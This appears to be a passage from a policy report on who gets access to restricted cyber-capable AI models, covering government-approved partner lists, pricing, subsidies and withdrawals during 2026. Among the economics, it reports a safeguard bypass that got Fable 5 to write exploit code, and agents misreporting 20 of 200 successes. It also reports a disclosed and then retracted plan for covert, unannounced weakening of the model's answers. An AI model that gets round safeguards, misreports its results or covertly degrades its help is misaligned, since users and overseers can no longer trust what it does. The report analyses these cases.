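The White House first intervened informally. According to the newsletter *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on April 30 that officials opposed Anthropic's plan to expand Glasswing from about 50 organizations to about 120. They worried that wider access would lead to misuse, and they doubted that Anthropic had enough compute to serve everyone without slowing down the government's own use of the model. The newsletter notes that in raising the second concern, the government was acting as a customer protecting its service.

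No law gave the White House a veto. Anthropic may have gone along because it needed good relations with a government it was already fighting in court over another matter, though this is the newsletter's guess. The White House's opposition did not last. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations, more than twice the 70 in dispute, after what it described as several weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others. The public never learned why officials changed their minds.

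President Trump's executive order of the same day, which also led to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, gave the government's role a formal outline. Under the text in the Federal Register, selection would go like this:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to determine which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. The developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
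3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get the model early.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licensing scheme. Early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the protection of critical infrastructure, but the order sets no criteria that an applicant could try to meet. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a hospital left off the list couldn't use the order to demand a place or an explanation.

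Officials began to influence the access lists before they had worked out the details. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group at the White House's request. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that the administration had approved roughly 20 customers, none of whom OpenAI had named. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) quotes a weaker statement from OpenAI, that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". That statement doesn't show whether officials could remove a name, because a company can share a list without asking permission.

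The government's power was clearer in Anthropic's case. An export directive had forced the company to switch off Mythos 5, and on the same Friday the government let it restore access for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

GPT-5.6 Sol was a general-purpose model, so the 20 customers got a head start on a commercial product as well as a security tool. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest model. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said. OpenAI also said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

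In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was now dictating which companies could use the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One said that future releases would need explicit government approval of the partners involved. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and said that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, nonetheless treated the change as a transfer of power from the developers to the government.

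One of CNBC's anonymous sources said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving access, but this is doubtful. The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse is separate from the process for reviewing new models. The source may have confused two parts of the order, or officials may have combined them in practice.

The dispute over who decides lets the developer and the government blame each other when a company is excluded, so neither has to explain the decision to the company.

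David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, objected for a different reason. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, he warned that the rest of the world wouldn't follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down". His argument is strongest where approval delays a general-purpose product that foreign rivals can sell freely, and weaker for a specialist hacking model that its own developers don't want to sell to everyone.

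### The unpublished criteria

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for its release. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies had read it and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A company that knows the rules can adapt its security and paperwork to them before its competitors know what to prepare.

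That month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner program as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". As the headline suggests, companies had trouble finding out how to join. A hospital or small software firm with no lobbyist in Washington presumably had more trouble than most.

On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a shift from June's government scrutiny to what Trump called "self-policing". Officials met the signatories again on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to aim for a review by an independent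 board committee by January 31, 2027.

These commitments cover how a company controls its own models. They don't replace the trusted partner program or supply its missing criteria, so the program's status in December is uncertain. The government probably doesn't approve every user of a restricted model, since Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access leaves little time for a federal review. Officials may still influence who gets a new model first or who gets the most dangerous capabilities.

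In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Toh and Jain recommend that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign models to tiers of access and publish the criteria for each tier and the evidence required. They prefer this to leaving the choice to developers, who can act quickly but whose work nobody checks, or to setting the tiers by law, which carries more authority but is slow and crude. They base their proposal for cooperation between countries on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical standards that computers use to communicate online.

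Published criteria would fix the confusion of September. But a national institute usually belongs to a government, so it may not be independent of the officials who want a say in the list. Companies follow internet standards mainly because their products otherwise wouldn't work with other companies' products. A developer has no such reason to obey a body that tells it to admit a rival or turn away a large customer. The proposal is also more precise about how to sort models than about how to choose between two hospitals that want the same model.

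### How access divides countries

Some organizations can't get access at all because the developer excludes their country. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its services in China or Russia. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. For example, a software firm in Singapore that is 60% owned by a Chinese parent can't use any Claude model, restricted or not.

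Anthropic's stated reasons were that such companies may have to share data or cooperate with their governments' intelligence services, and that a ban based only on location is easy to evade through a foreign subsidiary. Ownership is a crude measure of this risk. An ownership rule excludes a Chinese maker of hospital equipment that only wants to repair its own products, while an intelligence agency could still work through a front company with no visible Chinese owner. But developers can check ownership from documents, which they can't do for an intelligence service's future demands.

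American allies have had better prospects of getting access. Unnamed sources said in June that Anthropic planned to give Mythos to members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), to NATO, and to the South Korean companies Samsung and SK. These reports are weak evidence about any particular recipient, but they suggest that political alliances mattered as well as the importance of an organization's software.

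The European Union's alliance with the United States didn't guarantee it quick access. None of Glasswing's twelve launch partners had its headquarters in the EU. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited months for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's published examples of government users include national agencies in only three of the 27 member states, though the list may not be complete. Combs reports that during the wait, the US export directive briefly barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, even if they were inside the United States. European officials therefore depended on the US government's consent as well as the companies'.

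The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request access to general-purpose models to evaluate their risks. That power doesn't entitle ENISA, or a hospital in Lyon, to use the models for defense.

Most countries have neither an alliance that developers favor nor a market large enough to bargain with. Anthropic's June expansion of Glasswing added organizations from more than 15 countries. Even if that brought the total to 20 countries, more than 170 of the 193 members of the United Nations would have had no participating organization. The newer application routes may have reduced that number, but a government without a skilled security team would still struggle to use what it was offered. A trusted partner arrangement for the G7 countries would do little for the countries left out.

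### Choosing users in biology

Only life science researchers may apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI has a program called Rosalind Biodefense. For practical reasons, choosing who gets access is harder for both companies in biology than in cybersecurity.

One difficulty is the large number of honest applicants. Because Anthropic's public classifiers catch most biology research, a geneticist studying crop diseases may need approval for work that has nothing to do with weapons. In cybersecurity, the classifiers cover a narrower set of tasks.

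Ownership also doesn't settle who may work on pathogens. A security team can show that it owns the network it wants to attack, but nobody owns influenza, so the developer has to judge whether an applicant's employer, laboratory and project are plausible. False claims about these are harder to spot than false claims about owning a network.

Even a truthful application can come from a dangerous person. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, although a scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove it. If the FBI was right, the sender would have passed almost any check of identity, expertise and employer.

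The United States already has a stricter way to choose who may handle the most dangerous pathogens. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories register with the government, the FBI screens each person who needs access, and people who fail can appeal. A developer could require this clearance for access to its most sensitive biology capabilities, and much of the vetting would already be done. But the clearance is American, and it covers people who handle the pathogens physically. A vaccine designer who works only on a computer, or a public health laboratory in Nigeria, would need another way to qualify.

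## What access costs and who pays for it

An organization with access to a restricted model pays the developer for the text the model reads and writes. It also pays people to check the findings, fix the real flaws and follow the program's security rules. Developers have given away a lot of usage but have helped much less with that work, which can easily cost more.

### What the developers charge

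Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Input tokens are what the model reads, such as source code, and output tokens are what it writes. In April Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, which partners pay once Anthropic's introductory credits run out.

Searching for flaws takes much more reading than writing. With nine input tokens for every output token, a million tokens cost on average:

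**(9 × $25 + 1 × $125) ÷ 10 = $35**

OpenAI's restricted models cost less per token. In August, *GPT-5.6 Cyber*, OpenAI's developer page for the model, listed prices of $12.50 for input and $75 for output. GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 and $100, according to TrustList, a software directory. That is twice the price of GPT-6 Astra, which costs $10 and $50 according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the smaller general models, Sol and Luna, cost far less.

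| Model | Restricted? | Input, per million | Output, per million | Average at nine to one | Tokens for $2 million |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mythos Preview | Yes | $25 | $125 | $35 | 57 billion |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Yes | $20 | $100 | $28 | 71 billion |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | Yes | $12.50 | $75 | $18.75 | 107 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra | Partly | $10 | $50 | $14 | 143 billion |
| GPT-6 Sol | No | $2 | $10 | $2.80 | 714 billion |
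| GPT-6 Luna | No | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.14 | 14 trillion |

IAPS estimated that Mythos cost roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. The ratio depends on the smaller model chosen, and comparing prices per token can be misleading because a weaker model may need many more attempts to find the same flaw, or may never find it.

OpenAI charges more per token when a customer submits a large codebase in one request. If a request to GPT-5.6 Cyber contains more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price for the whole request and raises the output price by 50%. Submitting 300,000 input tokens therefore costs $7.50 in one request, but $3.75 if they are split evenly between two. OpenAI also limits how quickly customers can process a codebase, with higher limits for those who spend more. The lowest paid tier allows 500,000 tokens a minute, and the highest allows 40 million. The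 lower limit still allows over 21 billion tokens a month, so it is more likely to hold back a security firm with many clients than a single hospital.

### What a share of Glasswing's credits buys

Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing. Divided equally among the first 50 or so organizations, that is $2 million each, enough for about 57 billion tokens at the average price of $35 per million. Divided equally among all of the roughly 200 members from June, it would be $500,000 each, or about 14 billion tokens. Actual shares could differ, because Anthropic was not required to give a volunteer project as much as Google.

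A large organization could use up such a sum quickly. OpenAI says NATO has used "up to 300 billion raw input and output tokens per month" in its cybersecurity work. At that rate, 57 billion tokens would last less than six days, and the whole $100 million would last about nine and a half months.

The comparison is rough because NATO uses another company's models, which may divide text into tokens differently, and because "up to" describes its busiest month. A raw count probably also includes a lot of repetition, since an agent works in many small steps and may reread the same files and its own earlier notes at each one. Tucker (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO operators built and deployed agents in an exercise in November.

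Developers charge much less for repeated text because they can store and reuse the model's work on it, which is called caching. For GPT-6 Cyber, cached input costs $2 per million tokens instead of $20. If all of NATO's 300 billion tokens were for that model, with nine input tokens for every output token, the list price without caching would be $8.4 million a month. If nine tenths of the input came from the cache, it would be about $4 million, plus a charge for storing the text. NATO may pay much less than either figure, since it may use cheaper models or have negotiated a discount.

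### What the Linux search cost

OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost $1,213,430 in credits. Many outlets reported that it produced 948 results, but they disagree about what those results were. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, called them "potential issues", while other outlets called them exploits.

The 948 Linux kernel flaws are distinct, and OpenAI had at least one working exploit for each. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) relays OpenAI's account of the count. In mid-October, one group of AI agents picked out the parts of the kernel that an ordinary user's programs can reach. A second group searched those parts and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents then tried to trigger each one on an isolated machine and succeeded with 1,724. The last group wrote 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user full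 control of the machine. Some of these used the same flaw, so OpenAI grouped them by flaw, which left 948. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、新型サイバーAI「GPT-6 Cyber」公開 Linuxの脆弱性1724件を発見* (2026) gives the same breakdown.

| What you count | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 | $526 |
| Flaws that agents could trigger | 1,724 | $704 |
| Working exploits | 1,169 | $1,038 |
| Distinct flaws with a working exploit | 948 | $1,280 |
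| Those already patched in the main kernel after 10 days | 61 | $19,900 |

The fair price for a proven, serious flaw is therefore about $1,280. The cost in the last row will fall sharply as maintainers accept more patches, but only a patch protects a Linux user, and OpenAI had spent the whole $1.2 million before most of the patches were in the kernel. The Vanguard USA, this time citing CyberScoop, reported that the software's owners had already patched everything, which can't be right for Linux. A day later, ANI reported that OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical findings so far and was still working on other fixes.

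The $1.2 million also leaves out some costs. The figure is the tokens' value in API credits, so it doesn't show what OpenAI spent to run the model. It also excludes the wages of the security researchers who reviewed every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything went to the maintainers. That review was needed, because in an early run the researchers found that 20 of the agents' 200 claimed successes exploited a different flaw from the one assigned.

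The cost per flaw is falling fast. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol produced exploits for 166 flaws at a cost of $513,690, or about $3,100 each, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI: su IA encontró 948 exploits de privilegios en Linux*. Three months later the cost was about 59% lower. OpenAI also estimated that its 948 exploits would be worth $18.9 million to $66.3 million in hacking contests and bounty programs, or 16 to 55 times what it spent. Nobody could collect that much, because buyers would cut their prices if offered 948 exploits at once. But the estimate still suggests that a few good exploits could repay a criminal's token bill many times over. The hospital gets no such income from finding flaws in its own systems.

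The search covered 2.8 million lines of code, about 7% of the kernel, at about 43 cents a line. At that rate, a $2 million share of credits would cover about 4.6 million lines, and a $500,000 share about 1.2 million. Searching the whole kernel would cost around $17 million, but OpenAI chose to start with the parts that attackers could most easily use.

### The cost of acting on the findings

According to Help Net Security, OpenAI found that discovering possible flaws was easier than working out which were real and which to show maintainers first. Most organizations also have to write the fixes, test them and install them without breaking anything.

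Suppose the hospital wants to search its in-house appointment system, which has 100,000 lines of code, for flaws. The token price below comes from the Linux search, and the other numbers are invented. The search turns up 60 possible flaws, and each takes four hours to check. Fifty are real, and each takes 16 hours to repair and test. Meeting the program's security rules takes another 100 hours. Labor costs $80 an hour.

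| Expense | Hours | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tokens | – | $43,000 |
| Checking 60 findings | 240 | $19,200 |
| Repairing and testing 50 flaws | 800 | $64,000 |
| Meeting the access rules | 100 | $8,000 |
| Total | 1,140 | $134,200 |

Free credits would cover about a third of this cost. The hospital would still need 1,140 hours of staff time, roughly a third of a year's work for its two IT staff, who already have other duties. A model at a tenth of the price would save $38,700, or 29% of the total, if it found the same flaws. Halving the time per repair would save nearly as much, $32,000.

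Besides taking up a programmer's time, every patch is disruptive for hospitals and utilities because, as IAPS points out, they have to keep their systems running all day. IAPS recommends fixing the flaws that attackers are likely to use and protecting the remaining systems in other ways, for example by cutting them off from the internet. This would reduce a hospital's repair costs, but someone has to judge which flaws can wait, and the hospital may not have the expertise to do so.

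The access rules mainly burden small organizations. TrustList notes that OpenAI requires Daybreak Red organizations to use single sign-on, which gives each employee one centrally managed login, and to enforce a second proof of identity. A bank almost certainly has such a system already, but the hospital might have to buy one and would need someone to run it. In the example, this work costs $8,000 whether the hospital uses $1,000 or $1 million worth of tokens.

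The work of repairing open-source software often falls to volunteers. One way to relieve maintainers is to send people to help along with the findings (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenAI's partner Trail of Bits, a security firm, put its entire research organization to work on just 19 projects (SiliconANGLE, 2026), which is more help than most projects will ever get.

Some evidence suggests that the best-supported projects can cope. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on November 8 that "fixes are now coming in faster than the new reports", and added that this "sounds lovely if true" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*). But large companies pay many of the kernel's developers, so we can't infer much from Linux about a library that one person maintains in their spare time.

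### Credits, free scanning and public money

Most of the help on offer pays for the model, and only some of it pays for people.

| Way of paying | Who qualifies | What it covers | What happens when it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | Any approved user | Tokens | The user buys more |
| Glasswing credits, $100 million | Organizations that Anthropic admitted | Tokens | The user pays the list price |
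| Anthropic's donations, $4 million | Open-source security organizations | Money that can pay for people | They need another donor |
| Free scanning by the developer | Open-source projects | Searching, checking and help with patches | The project goes back to its own resources |
| OpenAI's $1 billion initiative | Essential services and others with few security resources, starting in the US | Access, training and technical support | OpenAI has announced no arrangement |
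| Public procurement | Organizations that a government chooses | Whatever the contract specifies | The government has to renew it |

Anthropic's $4 million in donations is small beside its $100 million in credits, but maintainers can be paid with donations and not with credits. At $100 an hour, $4 million would pay for 40,000 hours of work, or about 20 people for a year.

When scanning is free, the developer pays for the tokens and does much of the work. *Patch the Planet* describes how OpenAI's scheme for open-source projects filters out duplicates and likely false alarms before security engineers confirm the best findings by hand. The engineers also help write the patches, and the maintainers decide which to accept. By August, OpenAI had 41 projects under review and had committed $17 million in credits and direct support to open-source security. Those 41 projects are a tiny share of the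 open-source projects in use, and OpenAI can end the scheme at any time. The hospital can't use it for its appointment system, which isn't open source.

OpenAI's largest offer is aimed at organizations more like the hospital. On September 3, OpenAI announced in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) that it would spend $1 billion on subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships. Priority goes to operators of water systems and power grids, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI had already offered up to $1 million in free credits, access and technical help to states and utilities affected by attacks on US water systems.

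A billion dollars is a lot for one company to give, but many organizations qualify. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If they alone shared the money equally, each would get $20,000, enough to search about 46,000 lines of code at the Linux rate. Many small utilities have little code of their own and would benefit more from the training than from code searches. A pilot with MS-ISAC, which supports the security teams of state and local governments and public hospitals, combines access with guided training and practical help. OpenAI hasn't said publicly how much of the billion will pay for tokens and how much for people, so it's hard to tell how much will go to work like the hospital's 1,140 hours.

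OpenAI also wants recipients to use the $1 billion within six months, by early March 2027. The deadline makes sense if attackers will soon have comparable models. But new flaws will keep turning up after March, and a utility that has come to rely on the model may then have to pay full price. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* also warns that applying guarantees neither funding nor access.

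Governments could keep paying for longer than developers. IAPS wants US officials to negotiate agreements with developers that give federal agencies, contractors and some organizations outside government access to current and future models. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends that Congress fund defenses for open-source software, small and medium-sized businesses and infrastructure operators, including local utilities, and that the weakest of these also get technical expertise. Patches to free software libraries are public goods, so there is an obvious case for public funding. But public money would arrive more slowly than a developer's credits, and it wouldn't help organizations left out of the budget.

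### Do high prices ration compute or exclude the exposed?

The best argument for a high price is that compute is scarce, so some users have to go without when demand is high. A high price discourages people from using the most expensive model when they don't need it. Somebody who pays $28 per million tokens for GPT-6 Cyber has a good reason to sort routine alerts with Luna at 14 cents. If access were free for every member, a few large companies could run the best model on everything they own and leave little compute for anyone else.

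An organization's budget is a poor guide to how much harm it could prevent. Suppose there is capacity for one more billion-token search, which costs $35,000 at Mythos Preview's price. A bank expects the search to save it $100,000, so it pays. The same search at a hospital would prevent $500,000 of harm, mostly to patients, but the hospital has only $10,000 left. The bank gets the search, although the hospital's would have done five times as much good.

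A subsidy for the hospital alone would solve this. Lowering the price for everyone wouldn't, because the bank would buy more too. The subsidy could cover, say, 90% of the bill, so that the hospital paid $3,500 and still had some reason not to waste tokens. Credits that cover the whole bill and have to be used quickly remove that reason.

It's also unclear how far current prices reflect scarcity. If GPT-6 Cyber needs about as much compute as Astra, scarce chips don't explain why it costs twice as much. OpenAI might charge more to cover the cost of vetting and monitoring users, or because it judged that security firms would pay it. Anthropic also has to vet and monitor Mythos users, but it doesn't charge them extra per token.

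Even with free tokens, the hospital in the example would still face most of the cost. Token prices matter more to the security firms that could do the work for the hospital. A firm that searched 200 such appointment systems would owe about $8.7 million for tokens at the Linux rate and would have to pass that on to its clients. IAPS warns that service providers may struggle to offer affordable protection if the models are too expensive to run, and compares relying on such models to shooting down cheap drones with missiles that cost millions. Opus 5.5's results in Anthropic's test of known flaws suggest that cheaper models would often be good enough. A subsidy for the restricted model would do the most good on software that millions of people share, where the extra flaws the model finds are worth the price. For a single hospital's appointment system, a cheaper model would usually leave more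 money for repairs.

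## How long access lasts and how it is withdrawn

An organization that can pay for a restricted model, and for the people to act on what the model finds, may still lose access halfway through making repairs. Withdrawal means ending, suspending or reducing access that a developer or government has granted. Types of withdrawal differ in who can start them and how much time the user gets to prepare.

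| Form | What happens | Who can trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Access, a credit or a key reaches an end date that the user knew from the start | Nobody has to act |
| Retirement | The developer turns off an old model for all its users | The developer |
| Suspension | Access stops, perhaps temporarily | The developer, one of its suppliers, or a government |
| Termination | One customer's contract ends | The developer or the customer |
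| Silent reduction | The model still answers, but less well, and the user doesn't know | The developer |

### What notice the developers owe

Expiry is the easiest form of withdrawal to plan for. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on July 1 after the June suspension, most paid plans included it only through July 7, after which subscribers had to buy credits to use it. OpenAI's $1 billion of help also has an expiry date, with a six-month deadline for using it.

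Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page sets a minimum of 60 days' notice before a model is retired, and the company now gives little more than that. On November 23, 2026, it told developers that Opus 4.5 would stop working on January 22, exactly 60 days later. According to a version of the page from around the autumn of 2024, the company then gave at least six months' notice for most models and guaranteed each one until a specific date at least a year after launch. The current page still lists an earliest retirement date about a year after each launch, but calls it "tentative".

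The 60 days' notice applies to "publicly released models", and Mythos Preview was never publicly released. Anthropic marked it as deprecated on June 9, meaning that it still works but will be retired. In early December the retirement date was still "To be announced", so a Glasswing partner that had built its scanning around Mythos Preview couldn't tell from the page how much warning it would get.

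Anthropic emails retirement notices to customers who use the model directly through its API. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the versions they host. A hospital whose security firm uses the model on its behalf is not itself a customer for the model, so it learns of a retirement only if the firm tells it.

Anthropic usually has to give a customer 30 days before ending its contract. Under the commercial terms dated June 2025, which the archive ConductAtlas reproduces, a customer can leave at any time, but "Anthropic must provide 30 days prior Notice" if it ends the contract without a particular reason. A customer in breach gets 30 days to fix the breach. Anthropic can end the contract immediately if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from providing the service. These general terms cover the contract as a whole, but a user can lose a restricted capability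 faster than its account, because Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw verified cyber access at its own discretion.

The grounds for suspension are broader, and include a change that would cause "a material increase in the cost of providing the Services" and a supplier cutting off something Anthropic needs. Anthropic accepts no liability for what customers lose as a result, according to ConductAtlas. If a hospital's scan stops for two weeks and an attacker gets in through a flaw the scan would have found, the hospital bears the whole loss.

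OpenAI's published terms deal more directly with reduced capability. In a 2025 copy of its services agreement, OpenAI promises to email customers if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality". The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, on 30 days' notice. The right to leave helps a company that can buy the same thing elsewhere, but does little for a defender who wanted the lost function. It also doesn't apply to changes in features that OpenAI offers on a beta or evaluation basis.

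### The June 2026 suspension

None of these periods helped Anthropic's customers in June. The company released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners on Tuesday, June 9, and by the end of that Friday it had to withdraw both from everyone.

Anthropic received the government's order by letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. Some accounts give a different date, perhaps partly because it was already June 13 in much of Asia. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

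The department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of weapons and sensitive technology abroad. US rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), so the order barred all foreign nationals from the two models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

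On its face, the order did not restrict American users, but it took effect immediately. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It could not check hundreds of millions of people on a Friday evening, so it switched both models off worldwide and left its other models on.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

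If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check it. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, part of the department that issued the order, tested the safeguards from before and after the episode and found both extraordinarily strong. Administration officials had a different complaint, claiming that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

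Anthropic regained permission to provide Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, first. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, reported that the list included more than 100 companies and institutions. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so these users had no assurance of keeping access. Fable 5 remained unavailable. This order makes sense if the government mainly wanted to know who the users were, since it could name the users of Mythos 5 but not those of Fable 5.

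On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick ended the license requirement entirely in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He did so after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look proactively for security risks and deal with them, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported. Anthropic restored access on July 1. Most users had been without the models for 19 days, and the approved American organizations for at least 14.

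Users got back a slightly different product. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it acknowledges that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The government's intervention therefore led to a small but visible permanent reduction in what Fable 5 will do for honest programmers.

### What defenders lost

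Axios reported that the loss of access had "stunted" the cyber capabilities of American allies. The security experts who signed the open letter against the cutoff expected repairs to slow. Neither claim includes a count of flaws that went unfixed, and nobody seems to have published one.

The damage probably varied a lot between users. Anthropic said every model except Fable 5 and Mythos 5 kept running, which should have included Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two new models, Mythos 5 scores far above Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development but only modestly above Mythos Preview. A Glasswing partner that could return to Mythos Preview may therefore have lost little more than the time it took to switch. An organization with access only to the public models had to use Opus 4.8, but this changed little for cybersecurity work because Fable 5's safeguards already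 passed those requests to Opus 4.8.

Epoch AI's count of serious flaws published by large organizations rose by more than half between June and July, so the suspension did not obviously reduce the count. This is weak evidence, because organizations had found many of those flaws weeks before they published them.

According to the National Law Review article, some ordinary businesses had built Fable 5 into internal tools and customer services, sometimes in software that adopts the newest model automatically. Those services could also fail, even at a company whose staff were all American. The suspension came only three days after launch, when few organizations can have depended heavily on either model, so the same order six months later would have done more harm.

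Government evaluators can also lose access. In 2026, British officials were reportedly blocked from testing US models until October. Unlike the June suspension, such a block doesn't stop anyone's patches, but it can interrupt estimates like AISI's of how far open-weight models lag behind. Those estimates are among the few independent signs a hospital or a small country has of how long it has to prepare. Testers usually depend on agreements with developers and governments, so the 30 or 60 days given to paying customers may not protect them.

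### Limits the user can't see

In the same week, Anthropic faced a separate complaint about Fable 5. In the 319-page system card for the new models, it had disclosed that Fable 5 would give deliberately weaker help with building advanced AI models, such as setting up the systems that train them, and that users would get no sign of this.

Only the limits on developing frontier AI were invisible to users. The original passage, which Willison (2026) reproduces, lists attempts to copy the model through distillation among the cases where users would see the safeguard, along with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Some accounts therefore mistakenly describe the hidden limits as a defense against copying. Where the hidden limits applied, Anthropic could alter the user's request before the model answered it, steer the model's internal activity, or slightly modify its parameters. It expected to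 affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Objections came quickly, including from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Anthropic was concerned that it might speed up rivals that lacked its safeguards. That concern may be sincere, but the rule also protected Anthropic's lead, and users could not check which purpose a particular weak answer served.

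Anthropic backed down within about a day and apologized, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests now go to Opus 4.8 and the user sees a notice, as with cybersecurity. Its explanation for the original secrecy, which Willison also reproduces, was that people can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so it takes longer to build and has to catch more harmless requests. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, which is a real advantage and the best argument for secrecy.

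For a defender, though, a silent limit would be worse than a refusal. If the model refuses to scan the hospital's appointment system, the hospital knows the code is unchecked and can try another tool, but if a silently limited model reports no flaws, the hospital stops looking. No one has shown that Anthropic applied invisible limits to security work, but a user who knows that a developer is willing to use them on other work has less reason to trust any clean result.

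### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

A company can also withdraw access with a long warning. Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI, had offered OpenAI's models to its users for nearly four years. After SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice on August 28 that it would end the contract, with a proposed shutoff 76 days later, on November 12.

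OpenAI decided to withdraw its models from Cursor after SpaceX acquired the company. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It also wanted to be sure that people would use its coming model, Astra, within the rules. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner, and OpenAI chose the longest notice period available. Cursor could have picked an earlier end date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

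OpenAI acted on a prediction about Cursor's new owner, which competes with it, and didn't accuse Cursor itself of misuse. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) treats the decision as a sign that access to models has become a competitive weapon. Both readings can be true, and either way the long notice limited the damage to developers. It also helped that existing models stayed available during the notice period, with only new ones withheld, and that developers could keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own accounts.

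### How notice affects a repair queue

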